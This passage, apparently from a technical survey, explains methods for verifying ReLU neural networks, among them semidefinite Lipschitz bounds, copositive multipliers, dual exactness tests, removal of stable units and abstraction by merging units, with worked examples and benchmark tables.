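If the two pre-activations move in the same direction, the outputs don't move in opposite directions, so both terms are nonnegative. If the pre-activations move in opposite directions, Δy1·Δy2 can be negative, but it is never below Δz1·Δz2, and the square is large enough to keep the sum positive.

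They also characterise every quadratic relation that holds for differences. The test fixes which units are active at each of the two inputs, which makes the changes in z and y linear functions of the sizes of the pre-activations. A relation is valid if and only if, for every such choice, the resulting quadratic expression is nonnegative for all nonnegative sizes. With n units, each input has 2^n activation patterns, so the test has 4^n conditions to check.

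Vahedi Noori and colleagues had at first conjectured that the diagonal multipliers were already all there is. They found small networks that disproved it. One has three inputs, three ReLU units in two layers, and two outputs:

| Method | Bound on L | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One multiplier per unit | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| The same, plus the new pair relation | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| All valid relations | 1.1817 | 3.6 s |

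The largest ratio among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the last bound is exact to the digits shown. The product of the layer norms for this network is about 2.53, so the diagonal multipliers had already removed most of the excess. Removing the remaining 6% required 64 conditions for three units. Ten units would require about a million, which makes the complete set unusable on a network with hundreds of units. The pair relation would scale better, but it did not improve the bound in this test.

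### Copositive multipliers

Ebihara and colleagues avoid the problem with differences by holding one of the two inputs fixed. They bound the largest distance B that the output can move from F(x0) when the input stays within ε of x0. The value F(x0) is a known constant, so only one input varies, and relations that hold at a single input, including coupled ones, are valid. Their condition for a network with one hidden layer is

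```
|F(x) − F(x0)|² − B² + τ·(ε² − |x − x0|²) + R(z, y)  ≤  0      for all x and y
```

Here τ ≥ 0 is the multiplier for the ball and R is the weighted sum of ReLU relations. Inside the ball, both the τ term and R are nonnegative, so the output changes by at most B. Unlike LipSDP, this program includes the biases and the ball, so its bound is local.

What sets the method apart is how many relations go into R. For a layer of n units, put the number 1, the n values y_i − z_i and the n values y_i into one vector s of length 2n + 1. No entry of s can be negative, so every product of two entries gives a valid relation:

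- y_i·y_j ≥ 0
- y_i·(y_j − z_j) ≥ 0
- (y_i − z_i)·(y_j − z_j) ≥ 0
- y_i ≥ 0 and y_i ≥ z_i, from products with the entry 1

The most general way to combine them is sᵀQs, where Q is a copositive matrix. A matrix is copositive if sᵀQs ≥ 0 for every s with no negative entries, a weaker condition than positive semidefiniteness. Ebihara and colleagues add the equations y_i·(y_i − z_i) = 0, each with a multiplier that can be positive or negative.

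Deciding whether a matrix is copositive is hard (co-NP-complete), so the method uses only matrices Q whose entries are all nonnegative. A common larger choice is the sum of a nonnegative matrix and a positive semidefinite one. This would not improve the bound, because the positive semidefinite part adds squares to an expression that must be at most zero, which only makes the condition harder to satisfy.

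The nonnegative matrices already include the coupling that made the bound on d exact. Multiply out the left-hand side of that relation, use y_i·(y_i − z_i) = 0, and it becomes

```
y1·(y2 − z2) + y2·(y1 − z1)
```

This is the sum of two products from the list. Separate multipliers on the two products give a solver more freedom than one multiplier on their sum. Ebihara and colleagues prove that, in general, their set contains both the pairwise multipliers that Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas had used for safety verification and the O'Shea-Zames-Falb multipliers, a classical family from control theory. Enlarging the set of multipliers in a program can never worsen its bound.

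Even full copositive multipliers miss some relations. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also give the complete set of relations at a single input without a constant term, using 2^n conditions. They tested it on a feedback system with four ReLU units, scaling the units' influence on the system by a gain. With the complete set, they could prove stability up to a gain of about 1.10. With only copositive multipliers and the equations, in the relaxed form that a solver can handle, the proof failed at gains of about 0.70 and above.

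### A test for exactness

In favourable cases, Ebihara and colleagues use the dual of their program to find how far a computed upper bound lies above the true value, which can't be read from the bound alone. The dual is a companion problem that maximises where the original minimises, and they prove that the two have the same optimal value here.

The unknown in the dual is a matrix H with one row and column for the number 1, one for each input coordinate and one for each unit's output. Any real input x with unit outputs y gives such a matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is v_i·v_j, where v = (1, x, y). For the four-unit network at the corner (0, 0), h1 = 1 and the other unit outputs are 0, so v = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0).

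A matrix built this way has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. If the dual allowed only rank-one matrices, it would be the original problem of finding the input in the ball that moves the output furthest. That problem isn't convex, so the dual allows any positive semidefinite H that satisfies the ReLU relations and the ball constraint, both written in terms of products. These can include matrices that correspond to no input, and then the bound may be too high.

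The test is therefore to solve the program and check the rank of H. If the rank is one, the first column of H is v, which contains an input x* and unit outputs y*. The constraints on H then ensure that x* is in the ball and that each entry of y* satisfies the three relations that define ReLU. The hidden layer therefore outputs y* at x*, and the network's output moves by B there. This means the bound is exact, x* is a worst-case input, and x* − x0 is the direction in which the output moves furthest.

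Within the ball of radius √0.5 around the centre of the box, the four-unit network's output changes most at (0, 0), where it has fallen from 2 to 1. A solver that returned the matrix built from (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) would therefore have certified B = 1.

Ebihara and colleagues ran the test on a random network with three inputs, six units and three outputs, with ε = 0.1. Solving the program took 0.053 seconds and gave a bound of 0.1088, and H had rank one. They then ran the network on the extracted input, which lay at distance 0.1000 from x0, and found that the output had moved by 0.1088. This last step is a useful check because solvers return approximate matrices, and someone has to decide which small eigenvalues count as zero.

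The test requires enough multipliers. Each relation in R produces a constraint on H, and without all of these constraints a rank-one H may not describe what the network computes. Ebihara and colleagues point out that the smaller multiplier sets they compared with theirs do not give this test.

### When the test fails

If H has a higher rank, the bound is still valid but not necessarily exact. One harmless cause is a tie between optimal inputs. For example, ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) equals |u|, which on [−1, 1] is furthest from its value at 0 at both endpoints. The average of the two corresponding matrices is also optimal in the dual and has rank two. Interior-point solvers, the standard kind for semidefinite programs, tend to return such averages.

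The input part of the first column still lies in the ball, so running the network on it gives a lower bound on B. The true value lies between this and the semidefinite bound. The lower bound can be poor. For example, the averaged input for |u| is 0, where the output hasn't changed. An ordinary attack program will often find a better lower bound.

A robustness proof may not need an exact bound. If B is below the smallest margin at x0 divided by √2, the class can't change within the ball, whatever the rank of H. If B is above that value and H has rank above one, the result is "unknown", and the verifier has to split the ball or use another method. If B is above that value and H has rank one, the bound still doesn't settle the matter, because x*, the input that moves the scores furthest, may move them in favour of the right class. But x* is a natural candidate for a counterexample, and checking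 it takes one run of the network.

### Counting the unknowns

The simplest fully coupled program has one multiplier for each unit and one for each pair of units. For n units, the multipliers form a symmetric n × n matrix with n(n + 1)/2 independent entries, which is 5,050 for 100 units and 125,250 for 500.

At every step, an interior-point solver has to solve a system of linear equations with about as many equations as there are unknowns. With N unknowns the system has N² coefficients, and each takes 8 bytes in standard precision. The multipliers of Ebihara and colleagues form a larger matrix, of size 2n + 1, because they treat y_i and y_i − z_i separately:

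| Units | Entries, one per unit and pair | Memory | Entries, size 2n + 1 | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5,050 | 0.2 GB | 20,301 | 3.3 GB |
| 500 | 125,250 | 125 GB | 501,501 | 2,000 GB |

Memory therefore grows with the fourth power of the number of units, n. The arithmetic for one step grows with N³, or the sixth power of n, so going from 100 units to 500 multiplies the arithmetic by about 15,000. These figures assume that the solver stores the whole system, and a solver that exploits the system's structure can need less. They are consistent with the experience of Ebihara and colleagues, who call the program for a digit classifier with 500 units numerically intractable.

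Using one multiplier per unit reduces the unknowns to n + 1, which is why LipSDP can handle larger networks. Fazlyab and colleagues also offer a faster but less accurate version with one multiplier per layer, and suggest cutting a deep network into pieces and multiplying the pieces' Lipschitz constants. Even with few multipliers, the program takes a lot of computation to solve, because the matrix in the constraint still has a row for every input and every hidden unit, and the solver has to factorise matrices of that size at each step.

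### Coupling in blocks

A compromise is to couple units only within small groups. With 500 units in blocks of 10, each block needs a 20 × 20 matrix with 210 distinct entries, leaving out the constant. The 50 blocks have 10,500 entries in total, compared with about 500,000 for full coupling.

Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, tested such blocks on ACAS Xu, a standard set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance with six hidden layers. They computed ranges for the outputs rather than Lipschitz constants, so relations at a single input were enough and the coupling was valid. They first removed or simplified every unit that interval arithmetic showed to be stable. These are their results for the first output, averaged over the networks:

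| ReLU relations | Ranges of the hidden units | Width of the output range | Solver time per bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each unit separately | Interval arithmetic | 182.2 | 8.3 s |
| Coupled in blocks of up to 10 | Interval arithmetic | 128.2 | 239 s |
| Coupled in blocks of up to 10 | Tightened layer by layer | 93.1 | 258 s |

Coupling made the range 30% narrower and took 29 times as long. Tighter ranges for the hidden units then narrowed it by another 27% and added little time to the final program. But the 258 seconds do not include computing those tighter ranges, which required a further series of semidefinite programs that took up to 14.2 seconds each on average.

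Even the uncoupled program gave much narrower ranges than α-CROWN, a widely used verifier based on linear bounds, whose ranges had an average width of 373.3. But α-CROWN took only 3.1 seconds per network. When Khalife and colleagues gave α-CROWN their tightened ranges for the hidden units, its output ranges shrank by about a third, so some of the benefit of semidefinite programming can carry over to a faster method.

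### Timings from 2022

A set of benchmark runs from 2022 compares LipSDP with LipMIP, the exact method of Jordan and Dimakis, which uses mixed-integer programming to find the largest gradient over the input set. The networks had 32 units per layer, and the table gives each bound on the local Lipschitz constant with its running time:

| Depth | Product of layer norms | LipMIP | LipSDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
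| 2 | 29.25 | 15.42 in 6.8 s | 25.88 in 10.0 s |
| 4 | 36.99 | 12.32 in 382 s | 24.57 in 28.6 s |
| 8 | 180.87 | 18,938 when stopped at 1,000 s | 49.00 in 1,827 s |

At depth 2 the exact method, LipMIP, was both faster and tighter than LipSDP. At depth 4 LipSDP was 13 times as fast, but its bound was twice the exact value. At depth 8 LipMIP ran out of time with a bound about a hundred times looser than the product of layer norms. LipSDP's bound was nearly four times tighter than the product, but it took half an hour for a network with at most 256 hidden units. In the same runs, a method that combined linear bounds with branch and bound reached a bound of 30.32 in 60 seconds.

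The comparison is somewhat unfair to LipSDP because the runs measured the largest change in any coordinate, while LipSDP works with Euclidean distance. Converting between the two may account for part of LipSDP's gap.

LipSDP in its standard form ignores the input set, which is also a disadvantage when that set is small. It keeps a multiplier for every unit, stable or not, so a smaller radius neither tightens its bound nor shortens its running time. On a network with three layers and a width of 64, LipSDP returned 27.27 after 93 seconds at every radius from 0.01 to 0.2. LipMIP found the exact value, 15.49, in 8 seconds at radius 0.01. It needed 404 seconds at 0.05, and at 0.1 it ran out of time with a bound of 102.64.

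Solvers have improved since then. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), for example, splits LipSDP's large matrix constraint into smaller ones without changing the bound. Ebihara and colleagues instead shrank the network before setting up the program, by removing the units that cannot switch inside the ball.

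## Removing units whose sign is fixed near the input

A stable unit is linear over the whole input set, so it needs no ReLU there. Exact verifiers already use this to reduce the number of binary variables. For networks with one hidden layer, Ebihara and colleagues go further and remove the stable units, which leaves a smaller network that equals the original in a ball around the target input.

### Sorting the units

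The input set is the ball of all x within Euclidean distance ε of the target input x0. Unit i has pre-activation z_i = w_i·x + b_i, where w_i is its row of weights. Over the ball, z_i takes every value within ε·|w_i| of its value at x0, so the unit is

- always active if z_i(x0) ≥ ε·|w_i|
- always inactive if z_i(x0) ≤ −ε·|w_i|
- unstable otherwise

The inputs at which unit i switches form a hyperplane at distance |z_i(x0)|/|w_i| from x0. The unit is therefore unstable exactly when this hyperplane passes through the interior of the ball around x0.

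Ebihara and colleagues solved their six-unit random network whole, without removing anything. They print its weights, though, so anyone can sort its units at the radius they used, 0.1:

| Unit | Pre-activation at x0 | Largest change within the ball | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.493 | 0.083 | always inactive |
| 2 | 1.107 | 0.102 | always active |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.056 | always active |
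| 4 | −0.007 | 0.029 | unstable |
| 5 | 0.212 | 0.107 | always active |
| 6 | −0.001 | 0.080 | unstable |

Only two of the six units need a ReLU in this ball.

### Assembling the smaller network

The original network computes F(x) = d + Σ c_i·ReLU(w_i·x + b_i), where c_i holds the output weights of unit i and d is the output bias. Within the ball, an always-inactive unit contributes zero and an always-active one contributes c_i·(w_i·x + b_i). Dropping the former and taking the ReLU off the latter gives the reduced-order model:

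```
F_r(x) = d + Σ_active c_i·(w_i·x + b_i) + Σ_unstable c_i·ReLU(w_i·x + b_i)
```

The sum over active units is a linear function plus a constant, so one matrix and one vector represent them all, however many there are.

F_r equals F exactly at every x in the ball, because each term of F_r has the same value there as the corresponding term of F, and the terms missing from F_r are zero there.

For the four-unit network, take the ball of radius √0.5 around (0.5, 0.5), which contains the whole box. The pre-activation of h1 is 2 at the centre and changes by at most √2 × √0.5 = 1, so h1 is always active. By the same calculation, h2 stays between −3 and −1 and is always inactive. The pre-activations of h3 and h4 are zero at the centre, so both are unstable at any radius. The model is

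```
f = u1 + u2 + 1 − h3 − h4
```

with two ReLU units instead of four, and it equals the original on the whole box. At the corner (1, 0), for example, it gives 2 − 0.5 − 0.45 = 1.05, as before.

### A digit classifier with 500 units

Ebihara and colleagues built the method for a network they could not otherwise handle, a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs, 500 ReLU units and ten outputs. Their target was an image of a 2 that the network classifies correctly. At radius 0.1 around this image, only 26 of the 500 units are unstable.

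Removing the units whose sign is fixed near the input shrinks the matrix of multipliers in the semidefinite program from 501,501 distinct entries to 1,431. The solver's system of equations would then take about 16 megabytes instead of 2,000 gigabytes, by the estimate in the previous section. Solving the program took 2,289 seconds and gave a bound of 0.1416 on how far the output can move.

The dual matrix had rank one, so the exactness test succeeded. The image extracted from the matrix was at distance 0.1000 from the target, and the output there had changed by 0.1416. The reduced and original networks give the same output throughout the ball, so this image is also a worst case for the original 500-unit network.

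The smallest margin at the target was 0.7448 − 0.5347 = 0.2101, and dividing it by √2 gives a threshold of about 0.1485. The bound is below that, so no input in the ball changes the predicted digit, but the gap is less than 5%. If the output kept moving at the same rate at larger radii, the test would stop working at a radius of about 0.105.

A radius of 0.1 is also small for an image. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over 784 pixels, changes each by about 0.0036 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one step of a 256-level grey scale. Ebihara and colleagues solved the program for one image at one radius, so the result doesn't show how often the exactness test succeeds on networks of this size.

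Thirty-eight minutes is a long time for a network with 26 ReLU units. It probably takes this long because removing units does not remove inputs. The matrix in the constraint still has 811 rows (one for the constant, 784 for the pixels and 26 for the units), compared with 1,285 for the full network.

Most of the pixel rows could also be removed. The reduced model depends on the image only through 26 pre-activations and a linear function with ten outputs, so at most 36 directions in pixel space affect the output. Moving in any other direction takes the input further from the target without changing the output. A program with 36 rotated coordinates instead of the 784 pixels would therefore give the same bound, and its constraint would have only 63 rows.

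### An exact model can still have a loose bound

The equality F = F_r is a fact about the networks' outputs. How close a computed bound comes to the true minimum is a separate matter, and removing stable units affects it differently for different bounding methods. For the four-unit network, whose true minimum is 1.0, the lower bounds are:

| Method | Original, four units | Reduced, two units |
| --- | --- | --- |
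| Interval arithmetic | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Triangle relaxation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| LipSDP certificate | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Interval arithmetic gives no tighter bound here because u1 + u2 + 1 has the same lowest value as h1, and it still adds the worst cases of h3 and h4 as if the two were independent.

Removing fixed-sign units can't tighten the triangle relaxation either. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), a paper on speeding up branch and bound, defines a unit as stable when its relaxation has no gap. All the slack therefore comes from unstable units, and the reduction keeps all of them. In the two-unit network s = 1.2 − p1 − p2 from the discussion of exact verification, both units are unstable, so the reduction removes nothing, and the relaxation still gives a lower bound of −0.3 when the true minimum is 0.2.

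LipSDP gives a much tighter bound on the reduced model. Its bound for the original network had to cover the case where h3 and h4 are active while h1 is inactive, which never happens in the box. In the reduced model, u1 + u2 + 1 is a linear term that cannot switch off. Setting both remaining multipliers to 1.9 proves L ≤ 1.416, and the true value is √2 ≈ 1.414. LipSDP cannot use information about the input set directly, but the reduction builds that information into the model.

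Merging active units can also tighten interval bounds if their shared inputs cancel. On the right half of the box, where u1 is at least 0.5, h3 is active too. The u1 terms in h1 and h3 cancel, so the model becomes f = u2 + 1.5 − h4, and the interval bound on this half rises from 0.45 to 0.95.

Ebihara and colleagues point out that, for their semidefinite program, neither the reduced nor the full version always gives the tighter bound. The reduced program replaces an active unit's output by its pre-activation exactly, whereas the full program represents this relation only through inequalities and products. But the full program can also use products that involve removed units, such as h1·h3 ≥ 0, which the reduced program loses when h1 is removed. For the digit classifier, only the reduced program was small enough to solve, so the two bounds could not be compared.

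Removing the fixed-sign units doesn't reduce the worst case for an exact search either, because all the unstable units remain. It does leave a smaller network to bound at each step.

### Keeping ordinary layers in a deep network

The linear part of F_r connects the input directly to the output, bypassing the hidden layer. A deep network reduced this way would have such bypasses around every layer, but many verification programs accept only networks in which each layer takes its input from the layer before it. In *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) avoid the bypasses and call the resulting network REDNet.

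Their worked example has two inputs, v1 and v2, each between −1 and 1, one hidden layer of five units, and two outputs. Over this box, one unit is always inactive, three are always active and one, with output r, is unstable. Deleting the inactive unit and substituting for the active ones gives

```
y1 = v1 − v2 + 1 − r
y2 = 3·v1 + v2 + 7 + r
```

To put the linear parts back into the hidden layer, Zhong and colleagues give each output one new ReLU unit that never switches off. The expression 3·v1 + v2 + 7 is never below 3, so a ReLU leaves it unchanged. But v1 − v2 + 1 can be as low as −1, and a ReLU would cut it off. They therefore raise its bias by 1 and subtract the 1 again afterwards:

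```
m1 = ReLU(v1 − v2 + 2)         y1 = m1 − 1 − r
m2 = ReLU(3·v1 + v2 + 7)       y2 = m2 + r
```

The network now has three hidden units instead of five and an ordinary layered form.

Suppose a layer has k always-active units and the next layer has n units. The always-active units affect the next layer only through n linear functions, so n new units can replace them. This shrinks the layer only if k is greater than n. Zhong and colleagues therefore start at the last hidden layer, which feeds perhaps ten outputs, and work backwards, so that each layer they reach feeds one that has already shrunk.

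The four-unit network has one active unit and one output, so there is nothing to merge. Its REDNet form keeps h1 and has three units, one more than the model with the bypass. h1 still needs no binary variable because it never switches.

The equality holds in exact arithmetic, but Zhong and colleagues note that rounding errors remain. Murray used the same technique, adding a constant before a ReLU and cancelling it later, to build a network that misled a certifier, though with a bias of one million. REDNet's shifts only need to be large enough to keep the new units active, so rounding errors should be much less dangerous for networks with moderate ranges.

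Before reducing a residual network, in which some values skip layers and rejoin the calculation later, Zhong and colleagues need to convert it into a plain sequence of layers. They do this by carrying each skipping value through the intervening ReLU layers on always-active units, again with a shift that they cancel afterwards.

### Finding the stable units of a deep network

Beyond the first layer, deciding whether a unit is stable is NP-hard, so REDNet relies on bounds. Zhong and colleagues use CROWN, a fast method that propagates linear bounds through the network. A loose bound can make the reduced model larger than necessary, but it does not make the model incorrect.

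The reduction cannot use bounding methods that assume anything beyond the input set. During a branch-and-bound search, for example, a verifier may assume that one unit is inactive and use that to derive tighter ranges. A unit that is stable only under this assumption may change sign elsewhere in the input set, and removing it would break the equality between the reduced and original networks.

### How much REDNet removes

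Zhong and colleagues tested twelve image classifiers, with 24 to 37 robustness properties each. Names that start with M denote networks for handwritten digits and the others denote networks for small colour photographs. The sizes after reduction are averages over the properties:

| Network | Training against attacks | ReLU units | After reduction | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M_256x6 | none | 1,536 | 992 | 1.5 |
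| M_ConvMed | none | 5,704 | 2,211 | 2.6 |
| M_ConvBig | certified | 48,064 | 3,251 | 14.8 |
| M_SkipNet | certified | 71,650 | 7,019 | 10.2 |
| C_8_255Simp | none | 16,634 | 2,168 | 7.7 |
| C_WideKW | none | 6,244 | 567 | 11.0 |
| C_ConvBig | adversarial | 62,464 | 6,495 | 9.6 |
| C_Resnet4b | none | 14,436 | 7,607 | 1.9 |
| C_ResnetA | none | 11,364 | 4,655 | 2.4 |
| C_ResnetB | none | 11,364 | 4,426 | 2.6 |
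| C_100_Med | mixed | 55,460 | 2,395 | 23.2 |
| C_100_Large | mixed | 286,820 | 7,207 | 39.8 |

Adversarial training fits the network to inputs perturbed by an attack, certified training minimises a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, and mixed training combines the two.

The twelve networks shrank by an average factor of 10.6, and the largest reduction for a single property was a factor of 95. Two networks account for much of that average, and five shrank by a factor of less than three. The five networks trained against attacks shrank by an average factor of 19.5, compared with 4.2 for the other seven. These five are also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

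These factors apply to particular radii, most of them small. For C_ConvBig, each pixel could change by up to about 0.0078, or two steps on a 256-level scale. Zhong and colleagues note that a smaller radius gives more reduction.

### How much time it saves

They then ran three verifiers on the original and reduced networks. α,β-CROWN is a complete verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound. VeriNet is also complete and propagates intervals in symbolic form. PRIMA is incomplete and relaxes several ReLU units jointly. The counts are totals over the networks tested:

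| Verifier | Average speed-up | Properties proven before | Properties proven after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 1.52 | 335 | 346 |
| VeriNet | 1.65 | 81 | 102 |
| PRIMA | 1.99 | 61 | 98 |

VeriNet improved mostly because it can read the reduced versions of two networks whose original architecture it can't read. Those two networks account for 18 of its 21 extra proofs, and on the other six the total rose only from 81 to 84. PRIMA's gain is more substantial. It timed out on every property of the original C_100_Med and C_100_Large, but proved 21 of the 48 properties on the reduced versions.

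The speed-ups are far smaller than the reduction factors. On C_100_Large, α,β-CROWN had 40 times fewer units to process but ran only 2.5 times as fast, taking 5.7 seconds instead of 14.3. On M_256x6, which lost about a third of its units, the verifier ran 1.12 times as fast.

Zhong and colleagues give several reasons why the speedup from REDNet varies. PRIMA benefits most from narrower layers because the time it takes to compute bounds grows with the cube of the layer width, whereas α,β-CROWN's running time depends less on width. REDNet also turns convolutional layers, which have a repetitive structure that hardware can exploit, into general matrices that take longer to process. A branch-and-bound search can also split different units in the smaller network, which may help or hurt.

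Also, these verifiers already treat stable units exactly and with little computation, so removing those units saves only the overhead. Removing them can save much more in a semidefinite program that couples every pair of units, as the 500-unit classifier shows.

### One neighbourhood at a time

An exact reduction holds only for the input set used to sort the units. At (−1, −1), which is outside the box, the four-unit network outputs 0 and its two-unit model outputs −1.

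The reduced model depends on the target. In a ball of radius 0.1 around (0.2, 0.2), h3 and h4 are always inactive, and f is u1 + u2 + 1. Around (0.9, 0.2) they are always active, and f is 2.05 − u1 + 0.9u2. A model of either ball alone needs no ReLU units, but a single model that covers both must include h3 and h4, because their states differ between the balls.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, study a related obstacle in verifiers that store a proven range of values for a hidden layer and reuse it whenever a new query's values fall inside that range. A stored range that covers many queries must treat a unit as unstable if it is unstable in any of them. When the queries have different unstable units, their union can become so large that nothing can be proved from the stored range. Das and colleagues found that the potential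 for reuse varied widely across datasets and training methods, and was too low in some networks to expect any speed-up. A reduced model meant to serve many inputs would likewise have to keep every unit that is unstable for any of them.

Building a new model for each input is quick. REDNet's reduction took between 0.14 and 3.5 seconds on average, depending on the network. But each input also needs a new proof. At 2,289 seconds per image, checking 10,000 test images with the semidefinite program would take about nine months on one machine.

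### Larger radii and deeper layers

A larger ball reaches more switching surfaces, so more units become unstable. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, measured this on digit classifiers, letting every pixel change by up to a given radius. In a small network trained with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, 72.0% of the units were stable at radius 0.1, 34.8% at 0.2 and 6.2% at 0.3, where an exact reduction would remove very few units.

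In deeper networks, some units only appear unstable. Suppose the output f of the four-unit network fed a ReLU in a second hidden layer. Interval arithmetic bounds f between −0.05 and 3, so it would label that ReLU unstable, although f never falls below 1. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of 1.0, so it would correctly label the ReLU always active.

Tsay (2026) points out in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* that interval widths grow multiplicatively with depth, so each further layer multiplies any excess width.

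Tighter bounds make it possible to remove some of these units. On M_256x6, replacing CROWN with α-CROWN left 901 units instead of 992, but increased the reduction time from 0.14 to 3.1 seconds. On most of the other networks, the number of remaining units differed by less than 3%, so better bounds of this kind would not have changed REDNet's results much.

### Training for stable units

If too many units are unstable, the remaining option is to change the network. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) adds a training penalty for every unit whose computed lower and upper bounds have opposite signs. Liu and colleagues object that these bounds change with the radius, so the benefit may not carry over to other radii.

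Liu and colleagues penalise changes in the units' behaviour directly. For each training image, a few gradient steps search for a nearby image at which the hidden units respond most differently, and training then penalises that difference. Whether a unit keeps its sign is a yes-or-no matter with no useful gradient, so they measure the difference by the cosine of the angle between a layer's pre-activation vectors at the two images. The method computes no bounds, so a verifier still has to establish afterwards which units are stable.

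These are the shares of stable units in their largest digit classifier, which has about 1.9 million weights. Madry is another standard form of adversarial training, and all four versions were trained for radius 0.3:

| Training method | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES | 78.4% | 17.2% | 0.1% |
| Madry | 69.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| 2018 stability penalty | 48.4% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
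| Consistency penalty | 92.1% | 68.7% | 52.5% |

At radius 0.2, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 46.3% of the test images on the network trained with the consistency penalty, and for at most 2.3% on the other three networks. The penalized network's accuracy was 99.0%, compared with 99.1% to 99.3% for the others. At radius 0.3, α,β-CROWN proved no image robust on any of the four networks within its limit of 120 seconds per image, even though more than half the units of one network were stable. Even when a high share of units are stable, verification is still hard if the remaining units are numerous and have wide ranges.

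The loss of accuracy can be larger. Adding the consistency penalty to Madry training on the smallest network raised the share of stable units at radius 0.1 by 12.8 percentage points but lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. The share of images proven robust also fell by 7.6 points, despite the extra stability.

Tsay trains for stability over the whole input range instead of near individual inputs. The networks replace a complicated function inside a larger optimisation problem, and a solver has to search their entire input box. One training penalty is the average interval width of the hidden units. Another penalises each unstable unit's distance from stability, which is the smaller of −l and u when the unit's range is [l, u].

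In networks with three layers of 25 units, the width penalty cut the number of unstable units from 75 to between 32 and 43 on two standard two-input test functions. The solver exceeded its 1,800-second limit on the five-layer networks without a penalty. With the width penalty, it took less than a second for most network sizes on the simpler functions.

At that strength, the average test error across three functions was about the same as without a penalty for three-layer networks and 1.75 times as high for five-layer networks. A penalty ten times as strong raised the error to 4.8 times the error without a penalty for three layers and 11 times for five. These networks are tiny, but a unit that is stable over the whole box can be removed permanently, and the reduced model matches the original network exactly for every input in the box.

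## Merging units into a network that can only overestimate, and refining it

Removing stable units leaves every unstable unit in place, so it helps little when many units can switch. Shrinking the network further requires changing its outputs. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) build a smaller network whose output is never below the original's. Their property always has the form "this single output never exceeds c", so proving it for the smaller network also proves it for the original.

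The four-unit network fits this form after a change of sign, because f > 0 means the same as −f < 0. To cover several rival classes, one can add a unit ReLU(F_j − F_y) for each rival j and sum their outputs. The sum is positive exactly when some rival has a higher score than y.

### Labelling the units

Elboher and colleagues give each hidden unit two labels. A unit is *pos* if all its outgoing weights are positive and *neg* if they are all negative. It is *inc* if raising its output, with the rest of its layer held fixed, raises the network's output, and *dec* if doing so lowers it.

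Most units in a trained network fit neither pair of labels because their outgoing weights have mixed signs. Such a unit has to be split into copies first. Each copy keeps all the incoming weights and the bias, and the outgoing weights are divided among the copies. The procedure starts at the output, which is labelled inc, and works backwards.

Take a unit that feeds three units in the next layer, with weight 2 to an inc unit, 4 to a dec unit and −1 to another inc unit. It becomes three copies:

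- the copy with weight 2 is pos and inc
- the copy with weight 4 is pos and dec
- the copy with weight −1 is neg and dec

Together the copies send the next layer exactly what the original unit sent, so the network's output doesn't change. A unit needs at most four copies, so this step can quadruple the number of units in the network.

In the four-unit network, each hidden unit has a single outgoing weight, so none needs copying. With −f as the output, h3 and h4 are each pos and inc, and h1 and h2 are each neg and dec.

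### One merge, and why it can't lower the output

Two units in the same layer with the same labels can be merged. For inc units, write a1 and a2 for their incoming weights, b1 and b2 for their biases, and c1 and c2 for their outgoing weights. The merged unit has

```
incoming weight from input p:    max(a1_p, a2_p)
bias:                            max(b1, b2)
outgoing weight to unit q:       c1_q + c2_q
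```

For dec units, the minimum replaces the maximum.

To prove this for inc units, suppose that no input x_p to the layer is negative. Then max(a1_p, a2_p)·x_p is at least as large as both a1_p·x_p and a2_p·x_p. Summing over p and including the bias shows that the merged unit's pre-activation is at least as large as each of the two old ones. Because ReLU never decreases, the merged unit's output y is at least as large as the old units' outputs, y1 and y2.

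Raising the first unit's output from y1 to y in the original network, and then the second's from y2 to y, cannot lower the network's output, because both units are inc. After both changes, unit q in the next layer receives c1_q·y + c2_q·y from the two units, which is what it receives from the merged unit. The merged network's output is therefore at least the original's. The proof for dec units is the same with the inequalities at the merged units reversed.

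The proof never uses the pos and neg labels. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) drops them, so a unit needs at most two copies. In the example above, the copies with weights 4 and −1 are both dec and can stay together.

The proof requires the layer's inputs to be non-negative. This holds from the second hidden layer on, because those inputs are outputs of ReLU units. The first hidden layer receives the network's own inputs, which may be negative. For example, ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) equals |u|, and both units are inc. Merging them gives 2·ReLU(u), which is 0 at u = −1, where the original output is 1. The merged network then underestimates the output, and a proof based on it could be wrong.

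Shifting the inputs fixes this. If u lies in [−1, 1], we can write u = v − 1 with v in [0, 2] and absorb the constants into the biases. The merge then gives 2·ReLU(v + 1), which is always above |u|, though very loose. Elboher and colleagues state their lemma for every input and mention non-negativity only in a figure caption. The corresponding lemma of Liu, Xing and colleagues omits the condition. Implementations of either method should add the shift when inputs can be negative. The four-unit network doesn't need it because its inputs lie in [0, 1].

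### A harmless merge and a harmful one

Merging h3 and h4 gives a unit m = ReLU(u1 + 0.1u2 − 0.5) with outgoing weight 2. In terms of f, the three-unit network gives the lower bound

```
f ≥ h1 + h2 − 2m
```

The right-hand side has a minimum of 1.0 over the box, reached at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 0). This bound still equals the true minimum because h3 and h4 were almost identical.

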